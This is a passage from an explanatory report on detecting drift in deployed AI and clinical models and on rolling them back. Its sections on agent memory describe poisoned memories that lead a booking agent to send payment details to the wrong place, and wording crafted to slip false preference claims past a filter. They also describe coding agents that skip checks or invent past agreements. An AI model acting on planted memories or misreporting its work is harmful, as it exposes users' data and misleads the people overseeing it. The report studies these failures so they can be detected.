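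Suppose a programmer fixes the three extra faulty edits in every hundred before she saves her work, and the engineers measure errors in the saved code. The measured excess is zero, so S stays at 0 and the chart raises no alarm for as long as she keeps this up. A second chart that counted her extra corrections would rise to 2, 4 and then 6, but only if the software recorded them. If she gets tired and stops correcting the errors, the original chart will raise an alarm three weeks later, even though the assistant hasn't changed in the meantime. Separate tests are needed to find out what did change.

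Frequent updates can also keep the chart from signaling drift. If each version lasts two weeks and the engineers reset S to 0 for every new one, S never gets past 4, even though every version is 3 points worse than the reference. Carrying S over between versions avoids this.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Because a model's predictions can change the outcomes they predict (performativity), a chart of outcomes can also flag a model that is working well. If doctors respond to a correct sepsis warning with antibiotics that prevent the illness, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

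*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, calls such a prediction self-negating and gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. This kind of performativity makes a good model look bad, while the opposite kind, a self-fulfilling prediction, makes a bad model look good. For example, a model may predict that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and he dies. The records then show a correct prediction, even if he would have survived with treatment.

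The distortion changes as doctors learn how far to trust the model, so the engineers can't correct for it by building a constant into the reference rate. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would be readmitted without extra care, and a follow-up appointment halves a patient's risk. At first, wary doctors book appointments for 20 of the 100, spread evenly among them, and 54 are readmitted. A year later, the doctors trust the model and book appointments for 80, again spread evenly, and 36 are readmitted. The share of warnings that came true has fallen from 54 to 36 per cent, even though the model is as good as it was.

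### Checking the model on untreated patients

One remedy is to check the model only on patients who received no extra treatment, since its warnings haven't altered their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied when this works. But untreated patients are mostly those the model rated low-risk, so their average results don't represent everyone's. The mix of untreated patients also shifts as the model or doctors' trust in it changes.

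The researchers, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the FDA, therefore monitor conditional performance, which means comparing patients with the same predicted risk. Among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30 per cent, for example, do about 30 per cent have the event? The method is valid if either of two assumptions holds:

- Conditional exchangeability means that, among patients with the same predicted risk, those whom doctors treated would have fared the same without treatment as those who went untreated. The comparison can also take account of other facts in the records.
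- Time-constant selection bias allows doctors to pick out sicker patients for reasons that aren't in the records, as long as the resulting distortion stays the same. If the untreated patients' event rate is always 10 points too low, a rise from 20 to 28 per cent still reveals a true rise of 8 points.

In the simplest form of the chart, each untreated patient adds the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) minus the predicted risk. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.1 adds 0.9 if she has the event and −0.1 if she doesn't, so the sum stays near zero while the predictions are accurate. Because nobody knows when a change might have begun, the chart uses the starting point that gives the largest sum, positive or negative.

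The chart uses dynamic control limits because the mix of patients keeps changing, which would make a fixed limit h unsuitable. After each patient, the software uses the predictions that patients actually received to simulate many histories in which the model's performance has not changed. It then sets the limit so that only a planned share of those histories crosses it. In simulations with a planned false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the actual rate was higher when the chart started from too few patients, and approached 10 per cent as that number grew.

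After a large change in the simulated population, retraining the model delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. After a smaller change, the chart raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, because retraining often repaired the model before enough evidence had built up. The lack of an alarm is welcome in that case, but not when it happens because users correct the model's errors themselves. The method requires separate patients for retraining and monitoring, which leaves less data for each.

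Feng, Gossmann and colleagues also simulated three levels of trust in the predictions: doctors ignored them, treated patients at a rate equal to their predicted risk, or treated nearly everyone above 50 per cent risk and nearly nobody below it. When the change in risk affected low- and high-risk patients equally, trust made little difference to the delay in detection. When the change was greatest among high-risk patients, over-trust made detection much slower, because those patients received treatment and dropped out of the monitoring data. To observe 50 untreated high-risk patients, a hospital needs 100 high-risk patients if doctors treat half of them, and 1,000 if doctors treat 95 per cent.

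The method can also fail if doctors change how they choose patients. In the worst simulation, they began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor just as the model's performance changed, and the chance of detecting the change fell by 30 per cent. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues consider this unlikely, because doctors would have to know exactly when the model got worse.

They then applied the chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using 2,434 records from UCSF. They trained the model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019, froze it, and started monitoring in mid-December 2019 with a planned false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May, so detection took about half a year. The alarm could not distinguish between several possible causes: the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs,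 the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and infection may have affected patients' health.

When the researchers retrained the model after every 10 patients, they detected no change in its calibration (how well predicted risks match real event rates). But the comparison is uneven because setting aside patients for retraining delayed monitoring until October 2020, months after the apparent change, and the chart's starting data already included part of the pandemic. The study was also a reconstruction from old records, so no doctor had acted on the model's predictions.

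### Choosing what should trigger an alarm

Hospitals also have to decide what counts as a decline in a model's performance. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares three criteria for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. It uses causal reasoning about what would have happened to each patient under the treatment she didn't get. The model predicts a patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment, and the criteria apply to both predictions.

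| What triggers an alarm | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Too few of all predictions come true | Easy to understand | A decline in one group can disappear in the average |
| Too few come true in a chosen subgroup | Finds a decline in that group | Needs starting figures for every group |
| Predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup | Detected declines most reliably in the simulations | The model may have had this fault from the start |

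They tested each criterion on ordinary records and on data from appointments assigned at random, with the odds weighted towards the model's recommendation. This made six procedures, and a seventh ignored performativity. Under the first two criteria, the software gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely. A patient who had a 10 per cent chance of an appointment and got one counts ten times, to also represent nine similar patients who didn't. With ordinary records, the hospital has to estimate those chances in a preliminary study after deployment. The third criterion doesn't need these weights.

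The simulations covered 12 kinds of change, each beginning after 500 patients. The procedure that ignored performativity detected changes fastest when they affected everyone, partly because the share of warnings that came true had already dropped when doctors began using the model. In some other cases it was among the slowest. Checking for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful of the other methods, especially for small or narrow declines.

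Randomised data sped up detection when the model became less accurate for patients who had follow-up appointments, but slowed it when the fault affected patients without them, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group. The researchers conclude that it would be reasonable to check this model for overconfidence using ordinary records. This avoids randomising anyone's care, but it relies on the records containing every important reason for a doctor's decision.

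### Randomising the predictions

A hospital could plan its monitoring better if it knew in advance whether the model's predictions change outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a way to find out before deployment:

1. Toss a coin to give each case one of two predictions, such as "will be readmitted" or "will not".
2. Wait for the outcomes.
3. Use a statistical test to check whether the outcomes differ between the two groups.

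The coin toss matters because a real model gives different predictions to different kinds of people, whose outcomes would differ anyway. If a and b are the event rates in the two groups, the number of cases needed in each, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is about:

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

N is about 21 if the rates are 60 and 30 per cent, but about 4,100 if they are 32 and 30 per cent. Even these sizes are too small for a reliable test, because an average result would only just reach significance and the test would miss the effect about half the time. Finding it 80 per cent of the time would take roughly twice as many cases.

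Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available. They found a real example in data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the full set of men's data but had no detectable effect in the women's data. In repeated samples of 100,000 from the men's data, the test detected the effect only 52 per cent of the time, because the effect was tiny and very few recommendations led to a click. This is an indirect trial of the method, since an item's position isn't really a prediction.

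The test can also miss large effects that cancel out. If a prediction helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, the two groups the test compares have the same average outcome. Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that effects are similar across people and that outcomes arrive promptly and without errors.

Giving doctors in a hospital random predictions to act on could clearly hurt patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues mention a milder alternative, which is to randomly choose some patients whose doctors see no prediction. A hospital that never withholds the model's output may fail to notice when the model stops working, and would then keep exposing every patient to it. But withholding the output means some patients would miss a warning that could have helped them. This objection is weak for a new model of unproven benefit and much stronger for TREWS, a sepsis alert that reduced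 deaths in hospital, according to a study that Feng and colleagues cite.

A hospital could withhold predictions only from patients near the decision threshold, where doctors are least certain what to do. Less would be at stake for each patient, but the hospital would learn little about those at highest risk, the group in which over-trust hides changes most. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is subtle and testing for it would be unethical, deploying the model may be inappropriate unless another method can detect the effect. Testing a chat assistant raises fewer ethical problems, since a user who gets an occasional reply without her stored preferences usually loses little.

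### False alarms, delay and the burden on users

Every monitoring scheme trades false alarms against delay. In the earlier CUSUM example, raising the alarm limit h from 5 to 9 would move the alarm from week three to week five. If the assistant handles 10,000 requests a week, a rise of 3 percentage points in the error rate adds 300 errors a week, so the two-week delay would let through another 600. But a hospital that monitors 50 models, each with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, should expect five false alarms a year, and staff who have investigated several harmless alarms may investigate the next one less carefully.

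Checking more answers reduces false alarms without raising the limit. Suppose the assistant's normal error rate is 10 per cent, and people check a random sample of its answers each week. With k = 1 and h = 5, checking 100 answers a week would produce a false alarm roughly every four months. With 400, false alarms would be years apart, but at two minutes an answer, the checking would take more than 13 hours a week.

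Developers often leave drift detection to users by asking them for ratings. Participants in NIST's workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. A muscle-controlled cursor can record its user's effort without asking her anything, though closer monitoring takes away some of her privacy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for statistical tests that need few cases with known answers, which would reduce the work for everyone.

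### What hospitals and developers monitor today

In practice, monitoring is much less systematic than these methods assume. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

Hospitals do somewhat better. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 58.1 per cent of hospitals in 2024 evaluated or monitored their models after introducing them. The share that checked the accuracy of all or most models rose from 62.6 per cent in 2023 to 70.7 per cent in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45 to 56.9 per cent. But a one-off check would not detect drift. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports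 that most of the hospitals that monitored their models had no continuous drift detection. It also describes a COVID-19 model whose accuracy score averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The score varied between 0.66 and 0.74, so a single check could have recorded either extreme.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a deployed assistant called Hyperscribe, which listens to medical appointments and drafts entries for the patient's record. Its vendor, Canvas Medical, combined clinicians' feedback with technical logs, cost tracking and tests of each new version. Over three months the vendor received 107 comments, and the share reporting errors fell from 79 to 30 per cent. Some complaints, such as one that Hyperscribe had attributed a father's psychiatric history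 to the patient, led engineers to a specific fault.

Shah and colleagues see the fall in error reports as a sign that the repairs worked. The fall could also mean that clinicians had learned to avoid the assistant's weak points, had started correcting its notes without comment, or had given up reporting. The paper doesn't compare the number of complaints with the number of appointments, so its percentages can't rule out these explanations. The programme was also demanding, since 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing and checking the scoring guides for the tests.

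Responsibility for monitoring is often divided. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes the developer responsible for monitoring drift and system stability, and the organisation that adopts the product responsible for monitoring the safety of users and clinical work. It warns that relying on complaints and serious incidents alone is unlikely to be enough, and that data held in separate organisations may limit monitoring. This division makes coupled change easy to miss. For example, the developer may see a stable model while the hospital sees doctors spending longer on their notes, and neither has the records to connect the two.

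NIST's report suggests that this problem goes beyond medicine. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues say there is too little research on feedback loops between people and AI. One participant asked how to document changes in people's behaviour as they use these systems, and the report lists that question among the remaining gaps.

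## How can one tell whether the user or the model has changed?

When a CUSUM chart raises an alarm, engineers know that errors have risen but not why. The model or the user may have changed, or both may have changed in ways that make the model no longer suit the user. To find out, the engineers would have to test each version of the model with each version of the user.

In the earlier example of the muscle-controlled cursor, the decoder doubled its gain, D, from 1 to 2 while the user halved her effort, u, from 1 to 0.5. The signal strength is 1 and she wants a speed of 1, so the error is the distance between D × u and 1.

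| | User before adapting (u = 1) | User after adapting (u = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Saved model (D = 1) | Speed 1, error 0 | Speed 0.5, error 0.5 |
| Current model (D = 2) | Speed 2, error 1 | Speed 1, error 0 |

The user and the model have both changed, and the changes cancel out, so the error is 0 both on the day of release and today. An engineer who compares only those two results may conclude that nothing has happened. Either change alone would have done harm. If the engineer rolls back the model, the cursor moves at half speed, because the decoder that worked perfectly at release no longer fits the user.

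Two reasonable tests of the current decoder would also give opposite results. Its error is 1 point higher than the saved decoder's on people who have never used either version, but 0.5 points lower on the current user.

How much error the engineer attributes to each change depends on which one she considers first. If she starts with the model's change, it raises the error from 0 to 1, and the user's change brings it back to 0. If she starts with the user's change, it raises the error from 0 to 0.5, and the model's change brings it back to 0. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one change depends on the other. If the two changes together had produced an error of 1.5, there would be no interaction, and the engineer could attribute 1 to the model and 0.5 to the user.

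Two changes that are harmless separately can also interact to cause harm. For example, the chat assistant's stored note and the user's own requests for brevity combined to make its answers too short. An engineer who checked either change by itself would find nothing wrong.

The electrodes may also be the cause. If the signal halves, the adapted user's cursor slows to 0.5 with the current decoder, just as it would if someone had restored the saved decoder. Engineers can check the signal separately, for example by asking the user to squeeze a handle with a known force and recording how much muscle activity reaches the electrodes.

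### Finding a user who has not adapted

Engineers can fairly easily reload a saved model and test it on the current user, as long as they record the first moments of the session separately. If each of her corrections removes a fifth of the remaining error, an error of 0.5 falls to about 0.26 after three corrections, so an average over the whole session would understate the initial mismatch. Engineers can't test the saved or the current model on the user as she was before, because she can't forget what she has learned on request.

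The developer can test new users in place of the existing user, assigning them at random to the saved or current model. Because they are new, neither group will have habits from the other version. But they may be younger or stronger than the existing user, and they lack whatever general skill she had before she started using the model.

Recordings from before the change have the advantage of containing her own muscle signals. If engineers play them through the current decoder, the cursor moves at speed 2, which matches the table. A real user would see the cursor moving too fast and ease off within seconds, but recorded signals don't change in response to the cursor. The recordings can therefore show the size of the initial error but not how long it would last.

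Sessions without the model can show whether the user's own skill has changed, if someone ran similar sessions before she started using it. The Polish colonoscopy study compared sessions this way. Such sessions can't show how well she would work with the saved model, and they are impossible with a muscle-controlled cursor.

### Why a fitted model of the user can mislead

Engineers can also try to calculate what the user is doing from the records of a session. For every 20 seconds of tracking, Madduri used linear regression to estimate an encoder, the table of 64 × 8 numbers that best reproduced the user's muscle activity from eight quantities on the screen. A change in the table seemed to show that the user had changed.

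Waggoner's objection is that the table also depends on the decoder:

1. The decoder changes from one 20-second stretch to the next.
2. A different decoder moves the cursor differently, so the user faces different situations, such as larger errors.
3. The regression summarises how she responded to the situations she faced, and has no information about any others.
4. The estimate can therefore change because the situations changed, even if her way of responding did not.

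Suppose a user pushes in proportion to the cursor's error, up to a maximum effort of 1. Early on, the decoder is poor and the errors are 2 to the left or right. She pushes with an effort of 1 each time, so the regression estimates half a unit of effort per unit of error. Later the decoder improves and the errors shrink to 1, but she still pushes with an effort of 1. The estimate doubles to one unit of effort per unit of error, even though her rule hasn't changed.

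The estimate can also stay the same when the user changes. Suppose she responds with 1.2 units of effort per unit of error for ten seconds and 0.8 for the next ten, and faces the same range of errors in both halves. The regression gives 1.0, as it would for someone who responded with 1.0 throughout.

Waggoner's theorem covers the second of these cases. It assumes that the decoder changes over time, that the user's situation depends on the decoder, her own actions and chance, and that each estimate comes from a limited amount of data. Then two different histories of user behaviour can produce exactly the same series of estimates. The proof compares a user whose table E never changes with one whose table is E + Δ, where Δ varies. If x stands for the quantities on the screen, the two users produce the same estimates whenever Δxxᵀ sums to zero over each stretch. In the example above, Δ is +0.2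 and then −0.2, so the differences cancel.

This condition is restrictive. If the user adopts a new rule and keeps to it for a whole stretch, nothing cancels unless the data lack variety. For example, two of the quantities might always rise and fall together, so that the regression can't separate their effects on her behavior. Madduri had 1,200 readings in each stretch to estimate the effect of eight quantities, and the target moved unpredictably, so a lasting change in a simple linear rule would probably have altered the estimates.

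Conversely, Waggoner argues, without a proof, that the estimate can change when the user hasn't. This is probably the bigger problem for the cursor experiment. The regression would find a person's rule whatever situations arose if the rule were exactly linear and random muscle activity did not feed back into the cursor errors. But people tire, have a maximum effort and ignore small errors, so their rules are unlikely to be linear.

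### How much of the cursor experiment this affects

Several of Madduri's results do not use the estimated encoders. Tracking error is calculated from the cursor and target, and the size of the decoder's numbers is measured directly from the decoder. Waggoner's objection therefore does not affect the findings that people tracked better with the slow decoder and that the penalty made the decoder weaker without a significant effect on tracking.

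The claims about the users themselves are less secure. One is that users changed less when the decoder was fast. Another is that they worked harder under the high penalty, which was inferred from larger encoder numbers. In both cases, the decoder's settings could have altered the estimates by changing what people saw on the screen.

Some details in Madduri's thesis fit this concern. The encoders did not generalise well, although a true description of someone's habits should carry over to new conditions. They were also less accurate when fitted to 60 seconds of data instead of 20. The decoder changed during those 60 seconds, and the user may have changed too. Within a trial, the estimates changed less and less, which Madduri takes as a sign that the user's behaviour was settling. But if the decoder was also settling, the situations it produced would have become more alike, which could also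 have made the estimates steadier.

The encoders changed less within a trial as the session went on, even though the decoder restarted with each trial. This pattern is harder to explain by the decoder alone and, like the fall in tracking errors, suggests that the participants themselves had changed. Madduri also found that the encoder results were consistent with more direct analyses of muscle activity.

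Waggoner's comment has no data or simulations, so it can't show how large the distortion was. Waggoner recommends treating the findings as facts about the user and decoder together. That is enough, for example, for an engineer choosing a learning rate, who mainly needs to know how well the pair performs. But someone deciding whether to restore a decoder or retrain its user needs to know which of them has changed.

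### Experiments that could separate them

Waggoner regards the problem as a limit of the experiment's design, which a new experiment could avoid, for example, by adding small random changes, or probes, to the decoder. Because a random-number generator chooses the probes, they can't be a response to anything the user did. They also widen the range of situations at every stage. In the example of the user with a maximum effort of 1, probes would produce some errors of size 1 early in the session as well as late. The engineers could then compare her response to errors of the same size and see that it had not changed.

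Probes make the cursor slightly less predictable, which may annoy a user who depends on it. They can also be used to steer people. Chasnov and colleagues' programs made small deliberate changes and measured how people responded, and one of them used the results to move people towards the program's goal.

A second option is to model explicitly how the user learns. The model represents her with a hidden state, z, such as the effort she has become used to making. One equation describes how z changes with the task and the decoder, and another describes how z and the task produce muscle activity. Merel and colleagues used an early model of this kind in their simulation. The method requires assumptions about how people learn. Under the assumption that people adjust gradually, if a user suddenly discovers a better grip, her improvement may be wrongly attributed to the decoder.

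Longer runs with fewer decoder restarts could also help. In Madduri's experiment, the decoder started afresh every five minutes, which mixed people's brief adjustments to each new decoder with lasting learning. Over several hours, the brief adjustments would have time to fade. Engineers could also freeze the decoder for part of the run. If muscle activity then changed while the task stayed the same, the cause would have to be the user or the electrodes. However, people may learn differently when the decoder is frozen, so this period may not represent ordinary use.

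### Has the user changed her mind?

Chat assistants are easier to investigate in one respect, because engineers can copy the assistant's memory, remove a note and rerun the same request. But the notes are also the assistant's record of the user, and a new note may not reflect a real change in the user.

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an agent that has recorded a user's preference for detailed technical explanations. In week six, the agent encounters a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may have been joking after a long answer. The sentence may also come from a document that somebody else wrote.

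An assistant could judge whether a user's preference has changed by looking at how recently the user confirmed the old preference and where the new statement came from. Hossain and colleagues prove that, for any rule using only these two facts, the share of false claims of change it accepts plus the share of genuine changes it rejects is at least 1 − δ. Here δ measures how different false claims and genuine changes look when someone imitates genuine changes as closely as possible, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If δ is 0.3, a rule that accepts 10 per cent of false claims must reject at least 60 per cent of genuine changes.

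CAPTURE therefore uses the whole history of the interaction. A trained model chooses whether to keep the old belief, add a new one, restrict the old one to a particular context, replace it, quarantine the new claim or ask the user. It asks when it is too uncertain about the other choices, at most about once every twelve interactions. A quarantined claim can't influence answers, and the system deletes it after 14 days unless more evidence supports it.

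Beliefs also fade at different speeds unless the user confirms them. After nine days of basic decay, a long-term preference keeps 91 per cent of its weight, a preference tied to one project keeps 41 per cent, and a goal for a single session keeps 1 per cent. A learned adjustment then modifies these weights.

The researchers built a test set of 2,400 synthetic conversations and held back 480 of them, from 96 simulated users, for the final test. Some users kept the same preferences, some changed them, and some made jokes or typing errors. Other conversations contained claims that did not come from the user.

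| Method | Genuine changes followed | Contaminated claims that affected a response | Jokes, errors and weak hints wrongly stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% |
| Accept only what arrives through the user | 74.1% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Standard network with the same training labels | 82.1% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

Most of CAPTURE's advantage over the simple rules came from training on labelled examples, since a standard network trained on the same labels did nearly as well. The rule that trusts only the user's own messages failed most often when users pasted in someone else's text. It let through 43.6 per cent of the claims in such text, compared with 17.5 per cent for CAPTURE. But when the researchers searched for wording to get past each system, CAPTURE's overall failure rate rose from 11.5 to 24.7 per cent, no better than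 the simple rule's 22.1.

Hossain and colleagues also replayed the histories of 40 real people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks. CAPTURE kept most of its lead over a simpler system that replaces a note whenever a new statement contradicts it. However, the replay answered CAPTURE's questions with labels the participants had already provided, so the answers were always correct and took nobody any time. The researchers again supplied the contaminated claims themselves.

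CAPTURE has a more basic limit in cases of coupled change, because it is meant to determine whether a preference is really the user's, but not how she came to have it. The news reader who learned to like angry summaries would sincerely say that she preferred them, and the system should accept her statement as genuine. Its records would not show that the assistant had caused the preference.

### Which memory changed the assistant's behaviour?

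*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the memory responsible when an agent goes wrong. Suspicious wording is a poor guide to which memory is at fault. In the paper's example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories. The oddest-looking one has no effect, but a routine-looking one causes the agent to send the user's payment details to the wrong place.

They measure a memory's effect by replaying the task:

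1. Restore the agent to its state just before an action.
2. Let it finish the task with its original memories.
3. Restore it again, have a language model rewrite one memory to remove anything harmful, and let the agent finish with the same settings.
4. Record whether the rewriting changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, prevented a breach of the rules or allowed a failed task to succeed.
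5. Repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result for each of the four questions.

Like one column of the four-cell table, this method holds the request fixed while part of the assistant changes. But an agent with four memories needs four extra replays before every action, which is too slow for live use. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model to predict the replay results from what is known before the action. Running this model and rewriting the memories it flags added about 1.5 seconds to each task, while direct replay took roughly 20 times as long.

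The detector DriftGuard was tested on three sets of tasks with planted memories. One measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful memory above a randomly chosen harmless one. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, DriftGuard scored 0.94, 0.94 and 0.83, compared with 0.80, 0.85 and 0.73 for the best general-purpose language model given the same job.

Even a detector with these scores can raise many false alarms, because harmful memories are rare. They made up about 4 per cent of the hardest set. When Pan and colleagues allowed the detector to flag 10 per cent of harmless memories, it found 55 per cent of the harmful ones. In 1,000 memories, that means about 23 correct flags and 96 false ones. False flags may do little damage if rewriting preserves the useful content. But when the researchers set the threshold so low that the system rewrote nearly every memory, agents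 completed far fewer tasks.

Changing one memory at a time can also miss a fault that several memories share. The customer-service agent described earlier had collected many notes favouring refunds. Removing one would not change the behaviour, because the others would still produce it, so each note could look harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture such combinations. They also tested only planted memories. A note that was true when stored but is now out of date may be harder to recognise.

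### Looking for drift from outside

Both methods need access to the assistant's memory, but people who use a commercial assistant often have only their own prompts and its replies. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool for these users that looks for drift during long coding sessions, such as when an agent fails to check its work or invents past agreements.

The tool compares each of the user's prompts with short sentences that describe good and bad working habits. A good habit might be checking the live website after an update, and a bad one might be assuming that the update worked because the server is running. A program turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool then averages the prompt's similarity to the three closest good sentences and subtracts the same average for the three closest bad ones. If the averages are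 0.60 and 0.64, the score is −0.04, which is below the alarm threshold of −0.032, so the tool adds a warning to the agent's instructions.

On 100 prompts that Wang wrote, the tool's AUROC was 0.51 when the comparison sentences were general maxims, which is no better than guessing. It rose to 0.79 when the sentences described concrete actions, and to 0.84 with a better language program. The final figure of 0.92 is unreliable because Wang had added sentences modelled on test prompts that the tool got wrong. The paper's abstract gives 0.83 for separate prompts from real sessions, but Wang writes in the main text that the results for that set will follow.

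The warnings had little measurable effect on behaviour. Across six language models and 20 prompts, the average safety score given by another model rose from 0.83 to 0.84, but the increase was not statistically significant. Of the four behaviours Wang measured, only resistance to inventing past agreements improved significantly, from 0.80 to 0.87. With four tests, one result of that strength could easily be due to chance.

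The tool's bigger weakness in determining whether the user or the model has changed is that it examines what the user writes, not what the agent does. The score falls if a programmer grows careless and starts asking the agent to skip its tests, even if the agent hasn't changed. But if the agent starts skipping tests on its own, the score may not move until the programmer complains.

A user can get clearer evidence of whether the model has changed by saving a set of prompts and sending the same ones every month, several times each to allow for ordinary variation. Since the prompts stay the same, a lasting change in the answers must come from the assistant's weights, memory or settings. If she can switch memory off, sending the prompts with it on and off will help to show whether the stored notes are responsible.

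## What does a rollback restore?

If tests show that the model has changed for the worse, the developer can bring back an earlier version. How much this restores depends on which parts of the assistant have changed and what someone saved beforehand.

| Part | What someone must have saved | What comes back exactly | What doesn't come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | A full copy, with the software and settings that ran it | The model's probabilities for any given prompt | Later improvements; users' old habits |
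| Adapter | A dated copy, and the shared weights it belongs to | The personal model as it was on that date | Anything it has learned about the user since |
| Memory | A snapshot, or a log of every change | The stored text | Facts the user has mentioned since |
| Prompts and tools | The text, permissions and tool versions | The instructions and settings | The old behaviour of an outside service that has changed |
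| Data already used for training | A record of which data trained which version | The data set without the unwanted examples | Weights free of their influence, unless the developer retrains or has an older copy |
| Actions in the world | A log of actions, and a way to counteract each one | Some records, such as a deleted file with a backup | A secret that someone has read |

### Weights and adapters

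Copying saved weights back restores them exactly. With the same prompt, software and settings, the model gives the same probabilities as before, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Its performance may still differ if its users have changed, as in the earlier cursor example.

An adapter fits only the shared weights it was trained on. Loading March's adapter onto June's weights creates a combination that nobody has trained or tested, so the operator has to keep March's weights too.

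Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, argues that changes made in separable modules such as adapters are reversible in a way that changes to shared weights are not. Shared weights support many abilities, so no general procedure can separate a new behaviour from the old ones. Konduru proposes freezing the original weights and putting each new behaviour in a removable module.

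The paper measures recovery using Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which compares the probabilities two models give to possible next tokens. D is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

recoverability = 1 − D(original, after rollback) / D(original, adapted)

If adaptation produces a divergence of 0.4 and rollback reduces it to 0.1, recoverability is 0.75. A score of 1 means the original behaviour has returned on the tested prompts, and 0 means the rollback did not reduce the divergence.

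Konduru tested two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, on a fixed set of prompts. Removing enough of the module brought the remaining divergence below 0.000001 and recoverability to 1. Removing less left divergences from 0.002 to 18.6. When Konduru changed the weights directly, recoverability was always 0, and the divergence after a reset ranged from 0.17 to 14.7 in the smaller model and from 0.36 to 15.6 in the larger one, depending on the size of the change.

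That zero follows from the design of the experiment, because Konduru kept no copy of the original weights and the reset had nothing to restore. The paper's proof that returning to exactly the same parameters gives zero divergence applies equally to restoring a saved copy of shared weights. The frozen weights under an adapter are such a copy. The experiments therefore show why a developer should keep the original weights, but they don't show that weight changes are hard to reverse when a developer has kept them.

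The paper's results also conflict. One table lists the recoverability of weight changes as 0, but another lists it as 30 per cent for the 1.5B model, 40 per cent for the 3B model and 10 per cent for a 7B model that the description of the experiment doesn't mention. Konduru did not test prolonged reinforcement learning or several modules working together.

Adapters do make it practical to keep old versions, because they take up little storage. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An adapter 125 times smaller, as in the earlier example, takes up about 112 megabytes. Saving one version for each of a million users would then take 112 terabytes, compared with 14,000 for full models. But removing an adapter undoes all of the model's adaptation to the user, so to go back only a month, the operator needs last month's adapter.

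### Memory

Memory can be harder to roll back than weights because a faulty model's notes are mixed in with useful ones. Google's Vertex AI lets developers return a single memory to an earlier revision. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead saves the whole memory after every write, with a short description of what changed. When a user asks in ordinary words to undo something, the system searches the descriptions for the right version, restores it and hides later content from the agent.

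Restoring the whole memory keeps the notes consistent with each other. Suppose a user moves from Boston to New York, and the assistant records her new address and commute. If someone reverts only the address, the memory lists a home in Boston and a daily subway ride from Brooklyn. But restoring all of last month's memory also deletes good notes made since then, such as one about a nut allergy she mentioned last week.

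Deleting only the bad notes would avoid this, but their content may have spread. Systems that use a language model to write memories show it older ones while it writes new ones, so a detail can pass from note to note. In one run described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. *Forget the Lineage* also reports that mem0, a memory system for agents, copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

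*MemCut* (2026) measured how much information can still be recovered after a deletion. The researchers removed the entry in which a user had disclosed a fact, along with everything the system had derived from it. The assistants' success at answering questions about these facts fell by 12 to 50 percentage points, but 85 to 99 per cent of the facts were still recoverable from other stored evidence. When the researchers also searched for related entries and deleted them, 48 to 86 per cent were still recoverable. A claim that a faulty model made up should leave fewer traces than a true fact, because the user's own messages don't support it.

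Summaries can preserve either kind. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) tested this with invented secrets planted in conversation histories. Deleting only the original messages left a residue score of 0.20 with one model and 0.22 with another, according to a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026). Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the scores, and removing the secrets from every layer of memory reduced them to zero. To remove secrets from every layer, the software needs a record of where each note came from. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) treats a summary as a separate object, which survives the exact deletion of its source unless the software can use such a record to find it.

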